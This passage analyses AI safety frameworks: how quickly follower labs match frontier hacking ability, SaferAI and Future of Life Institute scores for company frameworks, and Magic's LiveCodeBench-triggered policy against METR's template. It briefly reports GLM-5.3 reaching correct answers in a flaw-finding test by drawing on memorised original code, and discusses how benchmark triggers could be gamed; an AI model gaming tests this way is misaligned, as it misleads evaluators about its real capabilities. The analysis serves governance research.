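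A follower already seems to have come close to the capability the frontier had on the first date. GPT-5.3-Codex is one of the two models that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short tasks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a little over four months after GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 would count as High under OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI was being cautious about a borderline case and GLM-5.2 lagged further on long attacks. But OpenAI thought a model with about this much skill at short hacking tasks needed stronger safeguards.

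If a lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Astra, a follower would reach its level between January and April 2027. Barry's figures narrow this to March or April. With the longer lag that AISI measured in 2025, a follower would get there between March and July.

The Seoul signatories had 265 days to write their frameworks, from 21 May 2024 to 10 February 2025. A company that started on the day OpenAI named Astra and took just as long would publish on 24 May 2027, a few weeks after the January-to-April window ends.

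A determined company could draft a document faster than that, but it would need longer to do the work the document promises, such as recruiting expert testers, building safeguards and checking that they hold. An open-weight developer has to finish that work before release because, as AISI points out, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once the weights are public. A deferred commitment is therefore useful to such a developer only if the company checks the condition while the weights are still private. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work.

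### Crossing several thresholds in one release

OpenAI had almost seven months between High and Critical to try out its safeguards. A follower may get less time between levels, because it is easier to catch up to a capability level than to reach it first.

One reason is that the leaders show what is possible, and somebody usually publishes a method. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to four months later, although R1 did not fully catch up. DeepSeek described its training method in a paper, so the next follower could start from that method.

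The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen steeply. Epoch estimates that Z.ai trained GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet GLM-4.7 scores almost 19 points higher on the ECI. A company that could not have afforded to build GPT-4 in 2023 might easily afford to build something much better now.

Follower developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already spent heavily to find out which kinds of reasoning work, and the follower gets much of the benefit for the price of the answers.

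Distillation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the stronger model refuses to help with hacking, its answers give the follower few examples of hacking to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak results, and reports a US official's unproven allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. If it is true, Kimi K3's general scores would be a poor guide to its hacking ability, and a threshold based on such scores would have been triggered too early.

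A follower can cross several thresholds at once even if it improves no faster than the leaders. Suppose a framework puts a threshold at every 4 points on the ECI. A leader that improves by 14 points a year and releases a model every three months gains 3.5 points per release, so it never crosses more than one threshold at a time. A follower that improves equally fast but releases one model a year gains 14 points per release and crosses at least three thresholds. It has to get the safeguards for all of them right at the same time, with no experience of running any of them.

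Z.ai only partly fits this pattern. Its models scored 141.4 on the ECI in September 2025, 144.6 in December, 146.6 in February and 149.9 in April. They improved at a rate of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the frontier, but in steps of about 2 or 3 points, much as a leader's models would.

Z.ai's models improved less smoothly at hacking. On a set of 100 tasks that Anthropic uses internally, in which a model must take full control of a running program, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none and GLM-5.3 at 4%, according to Kumari. The gain is small, but the models were only about two months apart. Baptista and Chen report that, according to Z.ai, the improvement came from giving the same base model longer and more varied further training. A framework that called for new tests only for a new base model would have missed the change.

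### Why a follower may be further behind than it looks

All these estimates describe the best followers. Edwards and Emberson use whichever open-weight model is ahead on each day, so their average lag can stay at four months while most companies are much further behind. When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, it had about the same ECI score as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scores below the original GPT-4, which was then thirteen months old. Companies such as Cohere and Naver may well trail by longer than Z.ai, and it would be unfair to hold them to a date based on the best follower's lag.

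A longer lag delays the problem but doesn't remove it. A company 18 months behind on hacking would reach Astra's level in March 2028. A company can reasonably plan never to reach that level only if it has stopped trying to build more capable general-purpose models.

Equal benchmark scores may also exaggerate how close a follower is. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can study, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI wrote to test translating working programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it no more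 than two months behind. On its own software test, CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

*How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more broadly and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Edwards and Emberson's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months, and a follower would match Astra in late April 2027. That would still be about a month before a company working at the Seoul pace had finished its framework.

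Some of the apparent hacking skill that models show in tests is memory of their training data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, a security company, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used the original code, which it remembered from training. Comparing the two versions helps to reveal the planted flaw, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both frontier and follower models and may not change the lag much.

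Some errors instead understate the followers' capabilities. AISI says it made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance and probably underestimated them slightly. Private benchmark operators sometimes use outside companies to host open-weight models, and *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

A model also doesn't need to match the frontier to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and worked backwards to the flaws. It built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It would have made little difference to Firefox users whether GLM-5.3 was five or seven months behind the frontier at the time.

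Followers may also be further behind than any public comparison suggests, because leading companies hold back some of their best models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected defenders. Edwards and Emberson include only models with enough public benchmark results, and they say their estimate probably understates the gap whenever a leader has a better unreleased model.

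People have less time to prepare for a follower's dangerous model than the lag suggests if the leading company keeps its own model private at first. Suppose a leading company builds a dangerous model in January and announces it in June, and a follower matches it in October. The lag is nine months, but the follower's safety staff, its regulator and the people its model might harm have had only four months' notice.

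## Whether stronger models come with stronger frameworks

If safety frameworks are proportionate to risk, the companies with the most capable models should have the strongest ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies on METR's list. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

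### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

SaferAI graded the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers its thresholds and how much risk it will accept. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how often and how thoroughly it tests its models. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who hears about them.

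Marks range from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%. One criterion asks whether a company has described, at least in words, how much risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists the outcomes it is trying to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Firm promises, such as "we will", also score higher than vague ones, such as "we may consider".

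No company scored above 50% in any of the four groups, and a composite of the industry's best practices scores only 54%. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard, and the differences between companies are more informative than the scores.

METR's December 2025 tally is a cruder check on those differences. Six companies have all nine elements METR looks for. Cohere has only four: security for its model weights, deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates.

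| Company | One of the five most capable | Framework score | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | No | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | No | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | No | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 5 |
| Magic | No | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | No | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 4 |

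The two sets of results agree closely. Across the twelve companies, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.89 after correcting for ties, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. But the tally can't distinguish between the six companies with all nine elements, whose scores in the SaferAI study range from 18% to 34%.

### Comparing the leaders with everyone else

SaferAI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the companies with the most capable models at the time. This grouping is much cruder than a capability index such as the ECI, since it treats xAI as equal to Anthropic and Cohere as equal to Microsoft. But it is enough to check whether companies with stronger models tend to have stronger frameworks.

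Pairing each of the five with each of the other seven makes 35 pairs. The company with the more capable models has the higher framework score in 29 pairs and the lower score in five, and one pair is tied. Subtracting five from 29 and dividing by 35 gives a rank correlation of 0.69. By the same calculation with METR's counts, the company with the more capable models is higher in 23 pairs, lower in four and tied in eight, for a correlation of 0.54.

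Both results are positive, as proportionality predicts, but twelve companies are too few to prove much. There are 792 ways to pick five companies out of twelve, and 20 of them would produce a correlation of at least 0.69, so chance alone would do as well about once in 40 tries. The correlation also depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them it falls to 0.48, which chance would match about once in seven or eight tries. Counting Meta as a follower would lower the 0.69 correlation to 0.59, and leaving out G42 would raise it to 0.83.

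The comparison also leaves out every company that published no framework. One of these is Z.ai, which was only months behind the frontier in 2026 and probably had better models than some of the companies in the table.

### Where the followers' frameworks are thinnest

The four groups of criteria differ much more than the overall scores show. For each group, the table below gives the average mark for the five leaders, the average for the other seven companies, and the result of the same pairing calculation.

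| Group of criteria | Five most capable | Other seven | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 11% | 1.00 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 24% | 12% | 1.00 |
| Risk treatment | 26% | 17% | 0.37 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 0.09 |

The five companies with the most capable models all scored higher than the other seven on both risk identification and risk analysis, but governance scores were almost unrelated to model capability.

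The followers are furthest behind the leaders on risk identification and analysis, which weakens the case that their lighter frameworks are proportionate. A follower with weak models can reasonably skip expensive safeguards, but it needs a threat model and a threshold to know that its models are weak enough. A proportionate framework should therefore be nearly as good as the leaders' on identification and analysis, and much thinner on risk treatment.

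A company can test its models on schedule without having decided which results should concern it, and Naver is an example. SaferAI gives Naver 90% for its testing schedule because the company promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance grows sixfold. But Naver scores only 7% on risk analysis, and METR does not credit it with capability thresholds.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the pattern. First, good threat models require biologists and security specialists. The leaders employ them, but a small follower may not. A follower could still reuse the leaders' published threat models with little effort, so a lack of specialists excuses only part of the gap. Second, xAI's score of 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve, distorts the figures for that category. Without xAI, the correlation for treatment would be 0.71, although the followers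 would still be proportionally furthest behind on identification.

### Companies that fit proportionality and companies that don't

Anthropic and OpenAI fit proportionality, since they have leading models and the two highest scores. Cohere and Naver also fit it, since they have weaker models and lower scores. But all four would fit minimal compliance too, so they don't help much in choosing between the explanations.

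xAI is the clearest mismatch. Its models were among the five most capable, yet its framework scored 16%, the same as NVIDIA's and less than those of three companies outside the leading group. Proportionality cannot explain this.

Neither explanation accounts for Google DeepMind, which has leading models, plenty of money and constant public attention but a middling framework. It scored 20% overall but only 12% on governance, below Naver's 18%. The way SaferAI marks may partly explain this. According to the study, Google DeepMind relies on discretionary wording, such as safety cases that "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a broader range of safety work than published commitments, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead.

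G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is the main exception among the followers. SaferAI ranked it third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and METR credits it with all nine elements. But SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A company that gets help from the organisation that set the criteria is likely to cover more of them, even if no one meant to favour it. METR's count suggests that the framework is fuller than most, but it can't show that G42 deserved third place.

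Existing business practices may also explain the scores of Microsoft and Amazon, which both got 18%. Both companies seem to have been strongest where other parts of their business had already done the work. Amazon has the highest score for securing models against theft, 74%, after writing nearly three pages of details such as encryption standards. As a cloud company, it has to provide such security anyway. Microsoft has the highest score for naming the executives who own each risk, and it also leads on internal audit because it says the framework falls under its existing corporate procedures. Drawing on existing work is sensible, but a company that wanted to promise only what it already did would write its framework the same way.

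Companies outside the leading five hold the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. They make up seven of the twelve companies, so they would hold about 38 if the best marks had nothing to do with capability. SaferAI suggests that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that smaller companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation is a good reason to be cautious about a smaller company that scores well.

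### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but includes some that have never published a framework. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, but also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

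In the overall score below, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The framework grade covers what a company has published about managing severe risks, and the testing grade covers the assessments it has carried out.

| Company | Overall score | Framework grade | Testing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
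| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, mistakenly swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. This contradicts the report's earlier statement that xAI came seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

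The experts' grades rank the five companies with frameworks in the same order as SaferAI's scores, except that Meta and Google DeepMind are swapped. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because SaferAI supplied the Future of Life Institute with its indicators and underlying evidence for this part of the index, although the experts set the grades themselves.

The other four companies have no framework, although the institute selected most of the nine for their strong models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, one step below xAI, which has published a framework. They got that grade partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The grades give a company little reason to write a framework if it can score nearly as well without one as with a weak one.

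The index also suggests that the leading companies have developed their frameworks further since SaferAI graded them. By June 2026, all five had published updated and fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. One would expect companies aiming for minimal compliance to revise their frameworks around new laws, but here the companies with the best models did so. However, the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause development.

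### Mistral's last place

Mistral entered the index for the first time and came last. The experts complained that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk, and the institute recommended that it publish a full safety framework. The company, which releases open-weight models, told AFP that the index's method did not suit its approach to developing models.

The reply has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing its safeguards through further training, and a company that gives away its weights can do little to prevent this. The Future of Life Institute also grades every company against the same absolute standards and makes no allowance for smaller developers with weaker models.

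However, most of what Mistral lacks has nothing to do with how it releases its models. An open-weight developer can still publish a framework, test its models before release, set up a channel for whistleblowers and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a completed survey back. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey and scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral had promised a framework in Seoul, so it lost marks partly for lacking something it had already agreed to produce.

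### What the marks can't measure

SaferAI scores what companies write, which may differ from what they do. It acknowledges that this would underrate a company with careful internal practices but a sparse document, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. SaferAI also gives more credit for making a commitment than for the commitment's quality. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

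The Future of Life Institute's grades for nine companies give some idea of how far the companies' conduct differs from their documents. Five got a lower grade for their testing than for their framework, and only Google DeepMind got a higher one. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship model could help people cause harm. The experts who graded them relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose, so even the testing grades could be unfair to a company that tests well but publishes little.

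Another objection is that the standards of aviation and nuclear power don't suit a company whose models trail the strongest ones. A nuclear operator has to plan for a possible meltdown, but a company whose chatbot can't help anyone build a weapon may face no comparable disaster. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and says it chose them because regulators and investors may expect a similar level of assurance from AI companies. That is a fair reason to apply the criteria to Anthropic, but a weaker reason to apply them in full to Cohere.

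If SaferAI had excused the seven followers from risk treatment altogether, they would have been exempt from most of the costly safeguards and even from promises about testing. Their mean score across the other three groups would have been slightly lower, at 14% instead of 15%, and Cohere's would have been 6% instead of 8%. The followers' low scores therefore don't come mainly from requirements that would be waived for companies with weak models.

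Gaps in governance are the hardest to excuse by pointing to weak models, because most of the missing measures would cost little at any level of capability. Seven of the twelve companies, including Amazon and Meta, scored zero for internal audit of AI risk, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of that risk. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee by naming four of its own officials, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

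If Cohere copied the industry's best passage on each governance criterion, its governance score would rise from 7% to 75% and its total from 8% to about 25%. That would move it from last place to third, just ahead of G42. Cohere would have to pay for annual outside audits to keep all those promises, but SaferAI would award the marks as soon as the promises were published.

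## Magic's policy and METR's template, where a benchmark score starts fuller duties

A company with weak models can put off most of its safety work and still bind itself, as long as it says in advance what will end the delay. Magic, an American coding startup, tried to do this in its mid-2024 AGI Readiness Policy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work.) SaferAI rated the policy at only 11%, but the policy was unusual in naming a public benchmark score at which Magic's lighter duties would end.

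The leading companies defer some of their safety work too. In the excerpts METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model at its Critical threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards, which means it had not yet specified them. Anthropic was unsure where to set its threshold for hacking, so it left that to a later version of its policy. xAI's first draft deferred even more, because it applied only to future models.

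Deferring fuller duties is reasonable while nobody knows how to test for a danger or contain it, but it becomes a problem if the company alone decides when those duties begin.

### What Magic promised

LiveCodeBench is a collection of competitive programming problems. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench*, a model has to write a program that produces the expected output on each problem's test cases. Magic's fuller duties start when one of its models scores above 50% on the benchmark at the end of a training run.

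Magic must then update its policy with a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it plans to use, before it develops its models much further or releases the model that passed 50%. If the tests are not ready in time, Magic promises to halt development until they are.

The 2024 text only sketches the dangers these tests would cover. Magic lists a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws, and one that can replace high-level AI researchers. It also lists a model that copies itself and funds itself through cybercrime, and potentially one that helps a non-expert make a pandemic pathogen. Magic calls these levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests, with advice from experts, before it deploys frontier coding models.

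Magic separately promises that before it publicly deploys a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance, it will test the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure "sufficient protective measures" are in place. It will adopt stronger security measures, such as tighter controls on access to the model's weights, only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the listed dangerous capabilities.

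Magic's engineers run the benchmark and must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes the 50% mark. The board also receives a quarterly report of the latest scores. In the passages METR quotes, Magic doesn't promise to give the scores to anyone outside the company. The board can raise the mark, with input from outside advisers, if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread without significant risk of catastrophe.

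### How high Magic set the bar

Magic set its threshold at almost exactly the score the best models had already reached. METR's template for pre-frontier developers gives a reference score of 48.8% for Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the strongest models available in mid-2024. The model had one attempt at each problem, and the problems were published between April and June 2024.

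The difference between 48.8% and 50% is too small to mean much. Even on all 1,055 problems now in LiveCodeBench, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on only two months of problems, so its margin of error was wider.

Other companies' models had probably passed 50% on the original LiveCodeBench by June 2025. That month, researchers from eight universities released LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate test built from leading programming contests, to challenge claims that AI had overtaken human programmers. Without external tools, the best models solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones, according to PPC Land's *new benchmark reveals ai coding limitations despite industry claims*. The researchers thought earlier tests had made models look better than this, so scores on the original were presumably higher.

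By September 2026, the best models scored far above the mark. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard with 90.52%. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) had reported 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, the first model from its new development process. These scores come from different versions of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with each other or with the 48.8%, but differences in method can't explain a gap of almost 40 points.

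Because of this, Magic's two conditions are no longer met at about the same time. In mid-2024, a model that scored above 50% would also have been at or near the frontier of coding, so Magic would have had to write the tests and run them at about the same time. If a Magic model scored 75% in late 2026, Magic would have to write the tests, but the model would be well short of the frontier, so the explicit promise to test before release would not apply. Magic would have to run the new tests on that model only if what it had just written required it.

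### What Magic has reported since

Magic's *100M Token Context Windows*, a company post from August 2024, announced LTM-2-mini, a model that can take in 100 million tokens (fragments of words) at once, or about 10 million lines of code. Magic tested this memory with very long prompts of shuffled pairs of random character strings, and asked the model to follow a chain from one pair to the next. This is a demanding test of recall, but it does not measure programming skill.

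Magic also described a prototype that did write code, but it was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and Magic said its code was "not good enough yet". The prototype would very probably have scored far below 50% on LiveCodeBench, although the post gives no score. By then, Magic was training a much larger model, LTM-2, on a new supercomputer.

LTM-2 does not seem to have been released, though neither of the two sources for this is authoritative. LLM Reference's *Magic*, a model tracker's page last checked in December 2026, lists LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model. Simplify's *Magical Labs*, a job-site profile, reports that Magic had raised $768 million by October 2026 but had no broadly released model.

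Simplify also describes a research update of 8 September 2026 in which Magic claimed to outperform public open base models. A base model has been trained to predict text, but not yet to follow instructions and reason through problems. If Magic's claim is right, the usual further training would probably take its model past 50%, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Magic could still argue that its condition has not been met, because the policy measures models "at the end of a training run" and doesn't specify whether the first stage of training counts as a run.

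Magic has apparently never published a LiveCodeBench score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the fuller duties have started. In December 2025, METR was still quoting the original policy, with its promise to develop the tests later. This would be consistent with Magic having trained no model that scored above 50% by then, having trained one and stopped to write the tests, or having trained one and carried on without them.

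### How METR's template differs

Like Magic's policy, METR's template starts with light duties and adds heavier ones later, but METR tries to specify more of the heavier duties. A company has only the light duties while three conditions hold. Its models must score below a general capability threshold, which METR suggests setting below the best models of early 2024, with a margin for safety. They must also score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests of biology, hacking and AI research. The company must not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the heavier "frontier measures" take effect immediately.

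The condition about training data covers a danger that general benchmark scores might not reveal. A small model trained on genetic sequences might help to design a pathogen even if it can't do school mathematics. METR adds that specialised biological design tools may need measures beyond those in the template.

By tying its general threshold to early 2024, the template also closes the loophole that the undated Seoul text leaves for a company that always stays a year behind the leaders. Such a company moves to the heavier track as its models approach the early-2024 level, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

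The company publishes its benchmark scores whenever it releases a model. Every three to six months, it also gives an outside auditor its latest scores and a forecast of when it will cross a threshold. It bases the forecast on how quickly scores rise with training computation. The auditor therefore learns about models the company hasn't released, and often about ones it hasn't built yet.

On the heavier track, the company must run a full capability evaluation on the first model that crosses any of the thresholds. It looks for tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do, then tries hard to get its own model to do them. This includes training the model to attempt harmful tasks, as someone who stole the weights might. If the model still fails, the company can make an inability claim, which states that the model lacks the dangerous ability. An internal committee and an outside organisation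 review the claim. If they can't rule the ability out, the company must apply the safeguards as though the model had it.

The company repeats the evaluation at least every six months, because better prompting and tools can improve a model after training. It must also evaluate any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one it evaluated. (Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of each calculation.)

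### An invented company on the template

METR's template leaves the thresholds blank for each company to fill in. In the example below, a fictional company called Larch has filled them in. The reference scores are METR's, and the other figures are made up.

| Test | What it measures | Reference score | Larch's threshold | January model | July model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 70% | 48% | 64% |
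| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 85% | 66% | 81% |
| ProtocolQA | Questions on laboratory methods | 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 50% | 37% | 46% |
| BioLP-Bench | Errors in laboratory instructions | 20% (GPT-4o) | 15% | 7% | 12% |
| eyeballvul | Security flaws in source code | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 22% | 43% |

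In January, Larch is on the light track because its model is below all six thresholds. Larch estimates from its earlier models that each doubling of effective compute adds about 7 points on LiveCodeBench. The current model scores 18 points below that benchmark's threshold, a gap of a little over two and a half doublings, so Larch expects a model with about six times the compute to reach it. Its next model, due in July, will use eight times as much. Larch tells its auditor that this model will probably reach the threshold, and it has six months to recruit testers and improve its security.

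The July model scores 43%, which crosses one threshold. It is below the other five and weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but crossing one is enough to require Larch to run the full evaluation before release. Within four weeks of starting, Larch must also confirm that its security is adequate for the model's capabilities. If it can't, it must stop frontier development until it can.

In October, Larch releases an improved version with 1.5 times the effective compute of the July model. That is less than a fourfold rise, so Larch can wait until January, when six months have passed, to repeat the evaluation. In April it trains a model with six times the compute of the October one, so it has to run the full evaluation straight away.

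Under Magic's rule, the fuller duties would not have started in July, because the score of 43% was below the 50% threshold. If the trend held, the October version would score about 47%, still too low, and the April model about 65%. The fuller duties would therefore start in April, nine months later than under Larch's version of the template, and the company would have to begin by writing the tests.

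Much of that delay comes from the 40% threshold, which Larch chose for itself. A less careful company could keep all of METR's procedures and set the threshold at 49%. METR advises setting the pre-hazard thresholds well below the performance of both human experts and the reference models, but a company can use the template without following this advice.

### How a score can mislead

LiveCodeBench Pro says that contamination, where a model remembers test problems from its training, had distorted earlier coding tests. METR's reference score uses only problems from a two-month period, presumably to exclude any the model had already seen.

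Contamination does less harm when a benchmark score triggers safety duties than when it is used to advertise a model. Memorised answers raise the score, so the fuller duties start too early, which costs the company money but puts nobody in danger. However, a company could also use contamination as an excuse to avoid those duties. If its model scored 55%, it could say that memorised answers inflated the result, then test the model on newer problems until it scored 45%.

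Newer problems may also be harder. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. If the test is 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard, the model scores 58% and the fuller duties start. If the next edition is 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard, the same model scores 42% and the duties don't start. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the best models scored 53% on medium problems and zero on hard ones, which suggests that real scores could depend on the mix at least as much as in this example.

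The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. A model with an independent 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score 40% with one attempt and 64% with two. Magic's condition, as METR quotes it, doesn't specify the number of attempts or the edition of the test. METR also doesn't say that Magic intends to elicit its models' full capabilities, so Magic could honestly report a score below 50% for a model that would do much better if Magic put more effort into eliciting them.

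Magic might replace LiveCodeBench altogether. Its policy allows it to modify its benchmarks with board approval, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a threshold on a different test was as strict as the old one. Vals AI has archived its LiveCodeBench leaderboard because the leading models now score too closely together to be worth comparing, and it no longer runs the test on new releases. Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't yet class the benchmark as saturated. Magic doesn't need to change the test for that reason, because it can still show whether a model behind the leaders has passed 50%.

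### One score for several dangers

Magic uses coding ability as the warning sign for all four dangers in its policy, including biological weapons. This is a reasonable shortcut for a coding company, since abilities in large models tend to improve together and Magic has little reason to teach its models biology. It would be a poor rule for a company that makes general chatbots, because its model might become useful in a laboratory before it became good at programming contests. METR's template uses LiveCodeBench only as a warning about AI research and has separate tests for biology and hacking.

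LiveCodeBench may not be the right test for Magic's speciality, because competition problems are short and Magic designs its models to work with millions of lines of code at once. Magic's prototype could add a password strength meter to a complex open-source program without human help when the company still considered the prototype's general coding inadequate. A later model might find security flaws that depend on distant parts of a large program but do badly at competition puzzles, so its LiveCodeBench score would not reveal that ability.

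Any single benchmark score is a poor substitute for a direct test of the danger. That matters less if the score triggers direct tests early enough, because a false alarm wastes only some of the company's time. METR's template errs toward testing early, since any one of several scores is enough to trigger the fuller duties.

### Whether the duties start in time

Magic measures its models at the end of a training run, when someone could already steal the model. In 2024 this was a small risk, because a model that had just passed 50% would have been no better at coding than some publicly available models. The risk grows if a company trains rarely and improves a lot each time. Magic has apparently released nothing since August 2024, and its next model could take it from below 50% to well above 80%. That model might be dangerous before Magic had written the tests to check.

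METR deals with this by asking for the forecast before training starts. On the heavier track, a company also needs an outside auditor's approval before it trains a larger version of its leading model. That approval must be based on evidence that the larger version won't cross a danger threshold without safeguards in place. Forecasts can be wrong, especially when a new training method produces a sudden improvement, but even a wrong forecast gives the auditor a claim to question.

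Magic's promise to halt is its main protection against being caught unprepared, and it could be expensive to keep. In August 2024 the company had about 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, a hypothetical price, three idle months would cost about $35 million. That gives Magic a good reason to write the tests early, but also to declare a short list of tests adequate, because Magic itself decides what "adequate" means.

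The most serious weakness in Magic's policy is that the duties triggered by its precise condition have almost no content yet. Magic could pass 50%, add two pages of simple tests to its policy and carry on without breaking any promise it made in 2024. METR's template is better because it sets out in advance what a full evaluation involves and who reviews it. But METR leaves the definitions of the dangerous capabilities blank, and it warns that its frontier measures may not be adequate for companies with the most advanced models.

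Magic had some excuse for leaving the content until later. It had 23 employees in August 2024, and tests for dangerous capabilities were changing quickly. Anything it wrote then might have been out of date by the time it was needed, and by waiting it could borrow better methods from leading developers. These reasons justify leaving the exact tests open, but they don't explain why Magic couldn't have promised that an outside expert would judge whether the tests were good enough.

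### Why a crude trigger is still worth having

Despite these faults, a score of 50% on a public test is much easier to check than a promise to assess risks "as appropriate", the phrase the Seoul commitments use for tests during training. Each company decides what is appropriate, so no outsider could show that it had broken the Seoul promise. If Magic releases a model, though, a customer could catch it breaking its own promise by running the public problems on the model and comparing the result with the policy. A former employee who remembered that a model scored 70% and no new tests followed could also make a specific complaint.

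The 50% mark is also evidence that Magic didn't write its policy only for show. Magic set the mark close to what the best models could already score, months before the Paris deadline, while it was training a large model that might have passed it within a year. A company that wanted to make an empty promise could have picked a much higher score or avoided numbers.

Outsiders can check a condition based on a public benchmark only if they can see the model or its score. Magic promised to report its scores to its board, and METR's template would also send them to an auditor, even for models that are never released to the public. Magic could let outsiders check without hiring anyone or revealing how its models work, by publishing the best LiveCodeBench score any of its models has achieved.

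## Cohere's case that enterprise use needs a different framework

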